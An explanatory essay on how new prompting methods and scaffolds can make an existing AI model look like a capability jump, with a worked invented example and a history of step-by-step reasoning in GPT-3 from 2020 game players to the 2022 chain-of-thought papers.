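# How new prompting methods can distort the dating of jumps in AI capability

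## What do researchers mean by a jump in capability, and by eliciting one?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of writing to continue the text it is given. Researchers track these models' progress by testing them and plotting the scores against time. A jump in capability is a score well above the trend of earlier scores. Eliciting a capability means getting an existing model to show it, through better wording, tools, surrounding software, repeated tries or a little further training. When someone finds a better way of asking, scores rise, sometimes enough to look like a jump, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

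### From training to a score

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes the stages of building a model. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the program, which adjusts its internal numbers (the weights) until it predicts text well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with examples of good answers or with rewards for correct ones. The developer then releases the model, either by publishing the weights for download or by letting people send it text over the internet. Running the finished model on someone's text is called inference, and the weights normally do not change during it. Rewording a question therefore needs no new training and takes almost no resources.

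A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers, and the score is usually the share that the model gets right. TriviaQA, for instance, consists of general-knowledge questions, and SWE-bench consists of bugs from real software projects that the model has to fix. A score such as 71% on TriviaQA depends on both the model and what the tester did to get answers from it.

### Ways of asking

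A prompt is the text a person sends to a model. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces a standard example. The simplest version gives an instruction to translate English to French, then the word "cheese" and an arrow for the model to complete. A one-shot prompt adds one solved case before the question ("sea otter", arrow, "loutre de mer"), and a few-shot prompt adds several.

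Eliciting a capability can change a model's score without any retraining. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that the model scored 64.3% on TriviaQA with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. The highest score was a record among systems that answered without looking anything up, including those trained further for the task.

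Step-by-step prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The tester can put worked solutions in the prompt or, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes, add "Let's think step by step". A model that has to give the answer to 17 × 24 immediately may well get it wrong. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add the two numbers.

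*NN Inner Monologue*, an overview by the independent writer Gwern, uses a toy model to explain why this helps. When a problem has several steps and one mistake spoils the answer, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the success rates of the steps. Five steps at 90% each give a correct answer about 60% of the time, and five at 99% give one about 95% of the time. So a prompt that makes each step slightly more reliable can raise the final score a lot.

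Developers now train reasoning models to work this way without any special prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates how these models differ from ordinary systems with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. An ordinary system immediately answered a sugar cube, while a reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

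A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A simple one might only connect the model to a calculator. On a SWE-bench task, the model writes a command to open a file or run the tests, and the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the next prompt. This cycle repeats until the repair is finished or the budget runs out. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats this loop as the most basic machinery of an agent. Many writers call the software a harness. Some use "scaffold" for the parts that a developer assembles beforehand and "harness" for what runs them, but the same paper notes that the two overlap in practice.

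*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes other elicitation methods, including generating many answers and picking the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses on medical tasks, defines an agent as a model together with the harness that runs it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. They give the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. The model scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a scaffold made by its developer.

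Changing either the model or the scaffold can change the score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, collects SWE-bench results in which scores with one scaffold rose from 49.0% to 73.2% as newer models replaced older ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds. Those figures come from separate reports, so other test conditions may also have differed. In a more tightly controlled comparison, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran models on the same 642 tasks in three scaffolds. Accuracy barely changed across scaffolds for two of the models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and only one of six pairwise comparisons showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points.

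### The dates of one result

A published score involves several dates, which can be far apart. The developer finishes training the model, then releases it, often months later. Someone finds the elicitation method, possibly long after the release. A tester then runs the model with that method, and the score is published later still. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, users discovered step-by-step prompting that July, and the academic paper that gave the method its usual name, chain-of-thought prompting, followed in 2022.

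Readers often cannot recover these dates from the published record. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Among the papers whose full text they could process, only 18.4% stated when the testing took place. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether the tester had switched reasoning on.

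Even a model's release date can be ambiguous, because developers keep updating models under the same name. When a paper named only "GPT-4", Gringras and Salahshoor had to use the date GPT-4 was first released.

Missing test dates may matter quite a bit. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far each paper's model trailed the best one available at the time of the test, using an index that Epoch AI, a research group, builds from many benchmarks. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, with test dates estimated where papers gave none. Among the 746 papers that gave a date, it was 3.52 points. Authors who take care to report dates may also choose newer models, so errors in the estimated dates may not explain the whole difference.

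### What a failed test leaves open

On 17 July 2020, a few weeks into using GPT-3, Gwern (2020) reminded other users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means having the model generate text, choosing each word partly at random. Gwern added that nearly every time GPT-3 had "failed", some other prompt and settings eventually worked.

That is one user's experience, but the reasoning applies generally. A correct answer shows that at least one way of asking works, but after a wrong answer, a tester would have to rule out every other way of asking to establish that the ability is absent.

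The elicitation gap puts a quantity on this. It is the difference between the score a model gets with a given method and the score it could get with the best possible one. Letting H stand for any elicitation method, scaffold or prompt, and H₀ for the method actually used:

elicitation gap = (highest B(M, H) over all methods H) − B(M, H₀)

Nobody can compute the first term, because it covers methods that no one has thought of yet. Researchers have only the best score so far, and the true value may be higher. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for cyberattacks, accordingly treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

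Failures can still provide some evidence of a model's limits. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed sorting failures by how easily a tester could fix them. Some are "spurious", such as when a bug cuts off part of the instructions or the model submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Others look "real", such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept and there is no obvious fix. A real failure that persists despite serious effort to fix it is decent evidence of a limit, but not proof. METR acknowledged that poor scaffolding might cause some real failures too, and described its scheme as informed guesswork that it had not tested. In a companion report, METR (2024) recommended adding a safety margin to test results to account for dangerous abilities that later elicitation might unlock.

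Eliciting a capability can be hard to distinguish from teaching the model, though a prompt that contains the answer clearly doesn't elicit anything. METR counted a failure as spurious if adding the same few facts to every prompt would fix it, such as today's date or how the tools work, and as real if each task needed its own hint. Tools also blur the distinction. When a scaffold supplies a calculator, the model and scaffold together can do arithmetic, but that doesn't show that the model can do it alone.

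A pass can also mislead. Models sometimes train on the questions that testers later use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls data contamination, and a memorised answer is weak evidence of skill. Gwern's remark is safest when the tester has ruled out memorised answers and lucky guesses.

### Sizing a jump

A trend break is a point where a series leaves its earlier trend. It can be a level shift, which is a one-off step after which growth continues at the old rate from a higher base, or a slope change, after which growth is faster or slower. The two may look identical on the day of the break, and telling them apart requires later data points.

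Some jumps in older technologies combined a step with a change of slope. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, includes two examples. In 1956 a British aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, set an airspeed record equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the growth of records rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. In 1987 a superconducting material brought 140 years of progress at once, and the rate of progress in that field rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

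The unit in these examples, years of earlier progress arriving at once, comes from a simple calculation:

jump in years = (observed score − predicted score) ÷ earlier yearly gain

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The trend predicted 610, so the jump is (800 − 610) ÷ 2, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. For a trend that grows by a constant percentage, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It assumes that faster growth will last only after two such jumps in a row.

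Whether a change counts as a jump depends heavily on the trend one assumes. The tonnages of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 show eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when measured against linear or exponential trends, but none against a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster. AI Impacts therefore reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend.

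The ten-year threshold is poorly suited to AI benchmarks. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, did not reach it, though the comparison rested on only two years of earlier results. If scores on a test marked out of 100 have been rising by ten points a year, the whole scale covers only ten years of progress, so even a perfect score would fall short of the threshold. For language models, even a jump of one or two years is notable.

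At that scale, a one-year dating error matters as much as the jump itself. Suppose the best score on a benchmark has climbed ten points a year and stood at 40 last January. This January someone publishes a 65. The trend predicted 50, so the jump is worth a year and a half of progress. It then turns out that last January's model scored the 65 with a new prompt. Had anyone known the prompt at the time, the record last January would have been 65 against a predicted 40, a jump of two and a half years. Scores would then have stayed flat for a year, unless newer models also gained from the prompt. A chart of published records, one that holds the prompting method fixed, and one that retests old models with new methods could each date the jump differently or show none. An analyst therefore has to decide which date and cause to assign it.

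## How can a new prompting method look like a better model?

A record score can rise because someone released a better model or because someone found a better way of using an existing one, and the chart looks the same either way. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a capability claim that leaves out the method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Writing every score as S(model, method), the quantity Zhang and colleagues call B(M, H), helps keep the two causes apart. For instance, GPT-3's TriviaQA results without and with solved examples become S(GPT-3, no examples) and S(GPT-3, few-shot).

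### Three ways to draw the chart

Most charts of AI progress plot the best score known at each date. This is the as-reported series:

as-reported score at a date = highest S(model, method) over all models and all methods available by then

It goes up when either list gets longer, and it never goes down. In practice nobody tries every pair, so the published record can be lower. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical analysis of benchmark scores, fits its growth curves to the running maximum of published results. AI Impacts' histories of older technologies likewise list the best thing known at each date, not the best thing possible.

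A fixed-method series tests every model in the same way and plots each score at the model's release date:

fixed-method score of a model = S(model, one chosen method)

A retrospective series also uses release dates, but gives each model, however old, the best method known today:

retrospective score of a model = highest S(model, method) over all methods known today

A new prompting method can raise an old model's score years after the model's release. An analyst who redraws the chart of scores after each new method may therefore date jumps in capability differently each time.

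### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. The best score rises by 5 points a year until 2020, when model A comes out. Model B comes out in 2022. Everyone asks models for the answer directly until 2022, when someone discovers step-by-step prompting.

| | Asked directly | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (2020) | 20 | 45 |
| Model B (2022) | 30 | 60 |

In 2020 the record is 20, because nobody knows the other method. In 2022 the record is 60. Two more years at the old rate would have brought it to 30, so the as-reported series is 30 points above trend, or six years of progress at once. The other two series give very different answers:

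| Series | 2020 | 2022 | Trend for 2022 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As-reported | 20 | 60 | 30 | 30 points (six years) |
| Fixed-method, asked directly | 20 | 30 | 30 | none |
| Retrospective | 45 | 60 | 55 | 5 points (one year) |

The result also depends on which method is held fixed. An analyst who used step-by-step prompting throughout would get 45 and 60, the same as the retrospective series, and would report a one-year jump instead of none.

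These calculations all assume that the old trend of 5 points a year holds under each method, which is a big assumption because the trend comes entirely from models asked directly. Checking it for the retrospective series would require retesting an older model. Suppose model Z, from 2018, scored 10 when asked directly. If it scores 35 when asked to work step by step, the retrospective series was also rising by 5 points a year before 2020, and the one-year jump in 2022 stands.

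But perhaps Z is too weak to benefit and still scores 10. The retrospective series is then 10, 45, 60. If the trend is 5 points a year, the 2020 score is 25 points higher than the previous score would predict, and the 2022 score is 5 points higher. Five of the six extra years of progress therefore move back to model A's release. An analyst who expected the rise from 10 to 45 to repeat would predict 80 in 2022 and conclude that progress had slowed. The scores for A and B alone are not enough to determine which of these histories is right.

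The choice of series also makes a large difference with real data. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. For one forecast they ran 17 models in the same simple scaffold, which provided a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For the other they added the best public results, which almost always used a different scaffold for each data point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use that model.

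Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% in January 2028 when they extrapolated from the simple scaffold, but around March 2026, nearly two years earlier, when they included the public results. The second forecast had a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts were only six months apart, probably because far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it.

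### Dividing the credit

In the invented example, the record rises by 40 points, from 20 for A asked directly to 60 for B asked step by step. The share due to the method depends on which change is counted first. If the method changes first, A's score rises from 20 to 45, and switching to B then raises it to 60, so the method accounts for 25 points and the model for 15. If the model changes first, the score rises from 20 to 30, and the new method then raises it to 60, so the model accounts for 10 points and the method for 30.

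Both calculations are correct. They differ because step-by-step prompting helps B more than it helps A, a case of model-method interaction:

interaction = [S(B, step by step) − S(B, direct)] − [S(A, step by step) − S(A, direct)] = 30 − 25 = 5

The 40 points consist of 10 that B gains without the new method, 25 that the method adds to the old model, and 5 that require both B and the method. An analyst who needs a single split can average the contributions found by changing the model first and by changing the method first, which gives the method 27.5 points and the model 12.5. Economists often use this approach, called Shapley decomposition. It treats both causes alike, but dividing the 5 points equally is a convention and doesn't show how much of them each cause produced.

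In an as-reported series, the order of events determines how the gain is split between the method and the model. If someone had found the method in 2021, the series would have been 20, 45, 60, with a four-year jump in 2021 and a two-year jump when B came out. If B had come out in January 2022 and the method that June, the series would have been 20, 30, 60, and B would have looked like an ordinary model. The four underlying scores are the same in both cases, but whichever improvement arrives second is credited with the 5 points.

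The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure performance. One scale is the odds of a correct answer, which is the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Step-by-step prompting multiplies A's odds by about 3.3 and B's by 3.5, so on this scale it helps the two models almost equally. The same improvement in odds adds more points to a score in the middle of a test's range than to one near the top or bottom.

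Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, found a case of this in METR's records of how AI agents do on tasks of different lengths. On tasks that take a person 15 to 60 minutes, success rates rose by 6 points a year before September 2024 and by 37 points a year from then on. A simple statistical model, in which each AI system has a single ability that rises over time, predicted a rise of 38.8 points a year for the same tasks, so the faster rise need not reflect a special gain on harder tasks.

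Rescaling can't explain every interaction. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports results on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research. Going from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 added about 18 points in one scaffold and nothing in another, although the reasoning settings also differed.

### How a small improvement becomes a large one

A gain of 25 points from rewording a question may seem implausible, but Gwern's toy model of multi-step problems, in *Inner Monologue*, shows where it could come from. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability P, then:

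chance of a correct final answer = Pⁿ

In the five-step case, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% adds 36 points to the final score. With twenty steps, the score would rise from 12% to 82%. Gwern guesses that getting the five-step improvement from larger models alone, with ordinary prompts, might take more than a tenfold increase in scale.

For a weak model, the same nine-point gain in P, from 50% to 59%, raises the five-step score only from 3% to 7%. So even a method that improves every model's steps equally will raise the stronger models' scores much more. This fits Gwern's explanation of why small models gain so little from step-by-step prompting: they make too many mistakes on each step to reach the right final answer.

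Gwern speculates that writing out the steps makes these models more reliable because they have no separate working memory for intermediate results. They would therefore have to use their own text as a notepad, which a model can't do if it must answer immediately.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of the listed words' numbers. When the models had to answer directly, even very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reach 80% accuracy on lists of more than six words. Writing out the steps let models handle considerably longer lists, and GPT-5, a reasoning model, managed 2,176 words.

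Sinha and colleagues also turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model completes at a given success rate:

number of steps = ln(success rate) ÷ ln(P)

If P is the chance that a model gets each step right, a model with P = 90% can complete a task of between six and seven steps half the time. With P = 99%, it can complete about 69 steps at the same success rate. A benchmark that reports the length of task a model can handle would therefore show a tenfold jump from a nine-point rise in P. The choice of unit can affect the apparent size of a jump as much as the prompting method does.

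Gringras and Salahshoor apply similar arithmetic to the test. If it has nine shortcomings, such as missing tools or reasoning left switched off, and each alone would lower the measured result to 95% of what the system can do, together they lower it to 63%. The two authors warn that the calculation assumes the shortcomings are independent, when in practice one setting can make up for another.

The toy model assumes that every step is equally reliable whatever came before, and that the language model can't catch its own mistakes. Both assumptions are often wrong. When Sinha and colleagues extended their adding task over many turns, accuracy on each turn fell as the conversation went on. It fell further when they planted wrong answers in the model's earlier replies. Step-by-step prompting did not prevent this further drop, but Qwen3 models trained to reason did not show it.

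Researchers disagree about how well the formula describes agents on realistic tasks. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. He withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after the analyst Gus Hamilton found that every model's failure rate seemed to fall as a task progressed.

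That correction may also be wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such curves cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the other half. Its average success is 64% on five-step tasks and 41% on twenty-step ones. A single value of P that fits the first figure would predict only 17% for the second. The failure rate therefore seems to fall during a task, although it is constant within each one.

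Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps but checking only the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time, largely because its prompt contained longer lists. So P can depend on n. The formula explains how a modest change in method could produce a dramatic change in score, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much a particular method raises scores.

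### How analysts get the jump wrong

An analyst who has only the as-reported series can date a jump too late. Model A could have scored 45 in 2020, but no score that high appears until 2022. If model Z gains nothing from step-by-step prompting, there was a large jump in 2020, and the chart shows it two years late. Some delay is hard to avoid, since people generally find methods by experimenting on models that are already out. Record-keeping can add to the delay. For example, when AI Impacts knows only that some progress happened between 2010 and 2015, it enters the progress under 2015.

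The easiest mistake is probably to credit the wrong cause. The record of 60 is listed under B, so readers will tend to credit B with all 40 points, when it accounts for between 10 and 15. Readers often can't correct this mistake from published scores, because new models and new scaffolds tend to come out together. Meng and colleagues searched the results on METR's hardest tasks, which take a person more than four hours, for a scaffold that researchers had used both before and after September 2024. When they limited the comparison to one such scaffold, they had only one later model, and it wasn't a reasoning model.

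The same problem arises when two teams each test their own model in their own best scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of three scaffolds on questions that require an agent to use tools, warns that forecasts based on such scores "silently embed the confound".

A new prompting method can also create most of an apparent jump in the models' ability. Suppose Z would have scored 35 with step-by-step prompting. Then the models improved steadily, except for one extra year's worth of progress in 2022. The other five extra years' worth came from the method, which would have raised the scores of Z and A by 25 points each. The as-reported series still correctly shows that people couldn't get a score of 50 in 2021 and could in 2022. But extending it as if it measured only the models' progress can give a misleading forecast. The record rose by 40 points in two years, so a naive forecast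 for 2024 is 100. If the next model improves on B by as much as B improved on A when both use step-by-step prompting, and nobody finds another method, the score will be 75.

A fixed-method series can also hide a jump if its method doesn't reveal it. When asked directly, B looks unremarkable. Gwern uses the term "hidden scaling" for a more extreme case, in which larger models do no better than smaller ones with plain prompts but clearly better when they write out the steps. A chart of the plain scores would be flat. The as-reported series can hide a slowdown. Suppose B had been no better than A, scoring 20 directly and 45 step by step. The record would still have risen from 20 to 45, three years ahead of trend, even though the models had not improved. Undiscovered methods can therefore make progress look either more abrupt or smoother than it was.

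## When was step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 found, and was it there from the start?

GPT-3 is the closest real counterpart to model A in the invented example. Readers who know only the academic papers will date its step-by-step reasoning to 2022, while those who have heard that players of a text game got it to solve arithmetic will date it to July 2020. Neither date is quite right, because the best-known 2022 scores came from a different model than the one the players used.

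### The players of July 2020

In May 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 was poor at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. From June 2020, a limited number of people could send text directly to the model. Others used it through AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types a character's actions and a language model writes what happens next. The game's paid Dragon setting ran on a version of GPT-3.

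Some of these players discussed the game on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list with the newest items first, places three 4chan entries earliest. In one, players got GPT-3 to reason by talking to Holo, a wolf character from an anime series. Another is a screenshot of arithmetic done with Lilly, a character from the game *Katawa Shoujo*. Just above the 4chan entries are two posts by a Twitter user, kleptid, from 17 July 2020, so the 4chan posts are at least as old if the list is in strict date order. Gwern wrote the remark about sampling and the absence of knowledge on the same day as kleptid's posts.

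The fiction helped get the model to write out its working. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, people rarely show their working in ordinary writing, so a model that imitates ordinary writing will usually go straight to an answer. In a scene where one character explains a sum to another step by step, the working is the natural thing to write next.

The fullest surviving record from that summer is probably Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), which prints long stretches of dialogue with the Dragon model. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He first asked it how to do this, and it generated a confused procedure that began by taking an item from an empty list. After more questions, he divided the task between two copies of the model. One split off the first number in the list, and the other added that number to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, they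 produced the correct totals of 9, 12, 16 and 21, though Robertson had to ask for a new reply twice.

The same transcripts show that this was unreliable. The model answered 5 for 0 plus 4 and 483 for 455 plus 38, adding that it had remembered to carry. After some coaching it got 278 plus 56 and 245 plus 76 right, then answered 1241 for 115 plus 23. One reader commented that people would tend to share cases in which a human had quietly done much of the work through the prompt, but thought only a little of that had happened here. Another reader tried the opening question, got a useless reply and asked how to set the game up.

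These posts show that in July 2020 GPT-3 could sometimes solve a multi-step arithmetic problem if a person broke it into steps. They don't give a success rate, because the players posted conversations rather than running tests.

Scores from 2020 do exist for a different kind of task, Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The GPT-3 paper had reported a score below chance. The directory lists a 2020 attempt by a user named Brockman, who had the model clarify the words first and reached 69% on the development questions. In *GPT 3*, a page of experiments with the model, Gwern puts the best result from prompting at over 70%, compared with 85% for the best system of the time. That is a large gain over the paper's score, though the better prompts did more than ask for steps.

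### From forum posts to papers

*NN Inner Monologue* lists the volunteer research group EleutherAI and several academic groups among those who later rediscovered the idea.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) included the GPT-3 prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which is very close to the sentence that became famous a year later. The paper demonstrated the prompt on a simple arithmetic problem but did not measure how often it worked. *Show Your Work* (Nye and colleagues, 2021) had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering. It relied mainly on further training, and putting examples in the prompt instead worked less well on its tasks.

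In January 2022 Wei and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their prompts included a few problems with worked solutions. In May 2022 Kojima, Gu and colleagues published *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They dropped the worked solutions and instead added "Let's think step by step".

The paper by Wei and colleagues appeared eighteen months after the players' discovery, and the one by Kojima and colleagues twenty-two months after it. Retellings often exaggerate the gap to "a few years", or omit 2020 and present the 2022 papers as the discovery. The players' part reached a general audience only in April 2026, when *The Atlantic* published Reisner's article "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning".

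In 2020, the players seem to have been the first to find that GPT-3 would work through a calculation for anyone who gave it the right text, although nobody had trained it to. Saying they invented step-by-step reasoning is a little generous, because Ling and colleagues had trained systems to write out reasons for their answers to algebra problems in 2017. Shwartz and colleagues, also in 2020, got GPT-2 and other models to break a commonsense question into smaller ones.

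### What the 2022 papers measured

Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests on text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They prompted it twice for each question. The first prompt ended with "Let's think step by step" and produced the reasoning. The second repeated the first prompt and the reasoning, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" so that a program could pick out the final answer. They always took the model's most likely next word, so repeating the test should give the same result.

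Two of the twelve question sets became the standard examples. MultiArith, from 2015, contains multi-step arithmetic word problems. GSM8K, from 2021, contains harder problems at primary-school level.

| Prompt given to text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
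| Eight solved examples with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

People usually compare the first row with the third, a gain of 61 points on MultiArith. That is the right comparison for measuring the effect of the added sentence. But few-shot prompting was already standard, so someone tracking this model's best known score would start from 33.8% and see a gain of about 45 points.

The exact wording mattered a lot. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing. The sentence that Reynolds and McDonell had printed in 2021 scored 72.2%, 6.5 points below the best phrase. Most of the gain was therefore available from a phrase that had already been published, though without a score.

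Some of the other gains are less solid than these two. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some inference, the added sentence appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below guessing, which suggests that the model's replies were not in a form the marking program could use. When Kojima and colleagues used the plainer phrase "The answer is" to ask for the answer, the direct score was 54.3% and the step-by-step score was 52.3%, so the gain vanished. With the same change, the gain on MultiArith remained almost as large, with a direct score of 22.7% and a step-by-step score of 79.3%.

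The method did not help on every test. On two sets of easier arithmetic problems that don't need several steps, scores changed little (from 74.6% to 78.0% and from 72.2% to 69.6%). On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. In some of these failures, the model's reasoning was sensible but its answer named three of the five options. This pattern fits the idea that the method works by letting a model keep track of intermediate results. It also means that a jump in "reasoning" dated from MultiArith would not show up on a test of general knowledge.

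Wei and colleagues got their most striking results from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). PaLM scored 17.9% on GSM8K with ordinary solved examples and 56.9% with worked solutions. Google described PaLM in April 2022, so these figures cannot have been in the January version of the paper, and anyone who dates the jump from that version could also get it wrong. A further method, which samples many chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer, raised the same model's score to 74.4%. A chart of GSM8K records could thus show three very different scores for PaLM within a single year.

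### Could the original GPT-3 do it?

Both the 17.7% and the 78.7% come from text-davinci-002, a later model than the original GPT-3, so the table above doesn't measure what GPT-3 could have done in 2020. Text-davinci-002 had the same lineage, but OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions and had used data from as late as June 2021. The two models are easy to confuse because the first version of the abstract by Kojima and colleagues described text-davinci-002 only as an "off-the-shelf 175B parameter model", and the original GPT-3 is the same size.

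Dating the ability requires S(GPT-3 of 2020, direct) and S(GPT-3 of 2020, step by step), and the famous pair of numbers includes neither. The paper by Wei and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, since the largest "GPT-3" in its published results is also text-davinci-002.

Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 family in April and May 2022. The largest model improved substantially when prompted to work step by step. Assuming OpenAI had not altered the model behind the name, this is good evidence that some ability to reason step by step was there from the start. The original GPT-3 finished training before the players' discovery, so it could not have learned the technique from descriptions of that discovery.

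Two things suggest that GPT-3 at release would have scored well below 78.7%. Kojima and colleagues focused on text-davinci-002 because it was the best performer that outsiders could use. And in Robertson's transcripts, GPT-3 loses carries and doesn't seem able to solve four in five multi-step problems.

The most useful comparison comes from GSM8K. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who created the benchmark, trained GPT-3 further on worked solutions to problems of this kind, and it scored 33%. Text-davinci-002 scored 40.7% without any such training, with one sentence added to the prompt. If the 2020 model already had the whole ability, adding that sentence would have had to improve its score more than training on the same type of problem did. This is possible, since training on a small set of solutions is not always the best way to bring out a skill, but it seems unlikely. A large part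 of the 40.7% probably came from OpenAI's changes to the model between 2020 and 2022.

However, the same project gives a reason not to underestimate the 2020 model. When Cobbe and colleagues let the trained GPT-3 try each problem many times and used a second trained model to pick the most promising solution, the score rose to 55%. A small group of children aged nine to twelve averaged 60% on some of the same problems. It is debatable whether the model's higher score counts as elicitation, because the training may have taught it some mathematics as well as drawn out existing ability. But the score shows how far people could push a GPT-3 model by the end of 2021 without building a larger one.

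The retest itself is also biased. Kojima and colleagues compared their sixteen phrases on text-davinci-002, and *GPT 3* warns that prompts do not necessarily transfer from one model to another. A model trained to follow instructions can be told to think. The original GPT-3 only continued text, so a scene with a patient wolf may well have been a better prompt for it than an instruction. Like every result of this kind, the result for the original model is therefore a lower bound on its ability.

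AI Dungeon's Dragon model was a version of GPT-3 that the game's developers had trained further on text adventures. This training more likely hindered the model's reasoning than produced it. *GPT 3* describes the adventure data as badly written and says that the game sent a player's first custom prompt to the older GPT-2. The researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used the game to collect questions that GPT-3 supposedly could not answer, but when Douglas Summers-Stay put the failures to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. Success in AI Dungeon is therefore fairly strong evidence that GPT-3 had an ability, while failure there is weak evidence that it lacked one.

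GPT-3 could reason step by step in 2020, but unreliably and only with a good deal of help from the user. The models of 2022 could do it reliably when prompted with one stock sentence. A retrospective series of MultiArith scores would therefore move part of the 2022 jump back to May 2020 and leave the rest in 2022. A GSM8K series could not have recorded anything in 2020, because the benchmark did not exist until 2021.

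### Flat curves that turned steep

Researchers plot scores against model size as well as date, to predict how the next, larger model will perform. Step-by-step prompting changed those plots too.

Before 2022, making models larger did not seem to help much with multi-step reasoning. Rae and colleagues at DeepMind had reported in 2021 that even models with more than 100 billion parameters struggled with it. Kojima and colleagues reproduced the pattern in models ranging from 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters. When they asked for answers directly, scores on MultiArith and GSM8K stayed mostly flat as model size increased. When they asked for steps, small models still scored very low, but scores climbed steeply among the largest models. This held for the original GPT-3 family, its instruction-trained successors and PaLM.

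Suzgun and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more broadly in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. From BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers, they took the 23 on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater and called this set BIG-Bench Hard. With worked steps in the prompt, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, did so on 17. On several tasks, scores were flat across all model sizes with direct prompting, but with step-by-step prompting they stayed low in smaller models and then rose sharply in larger ones.

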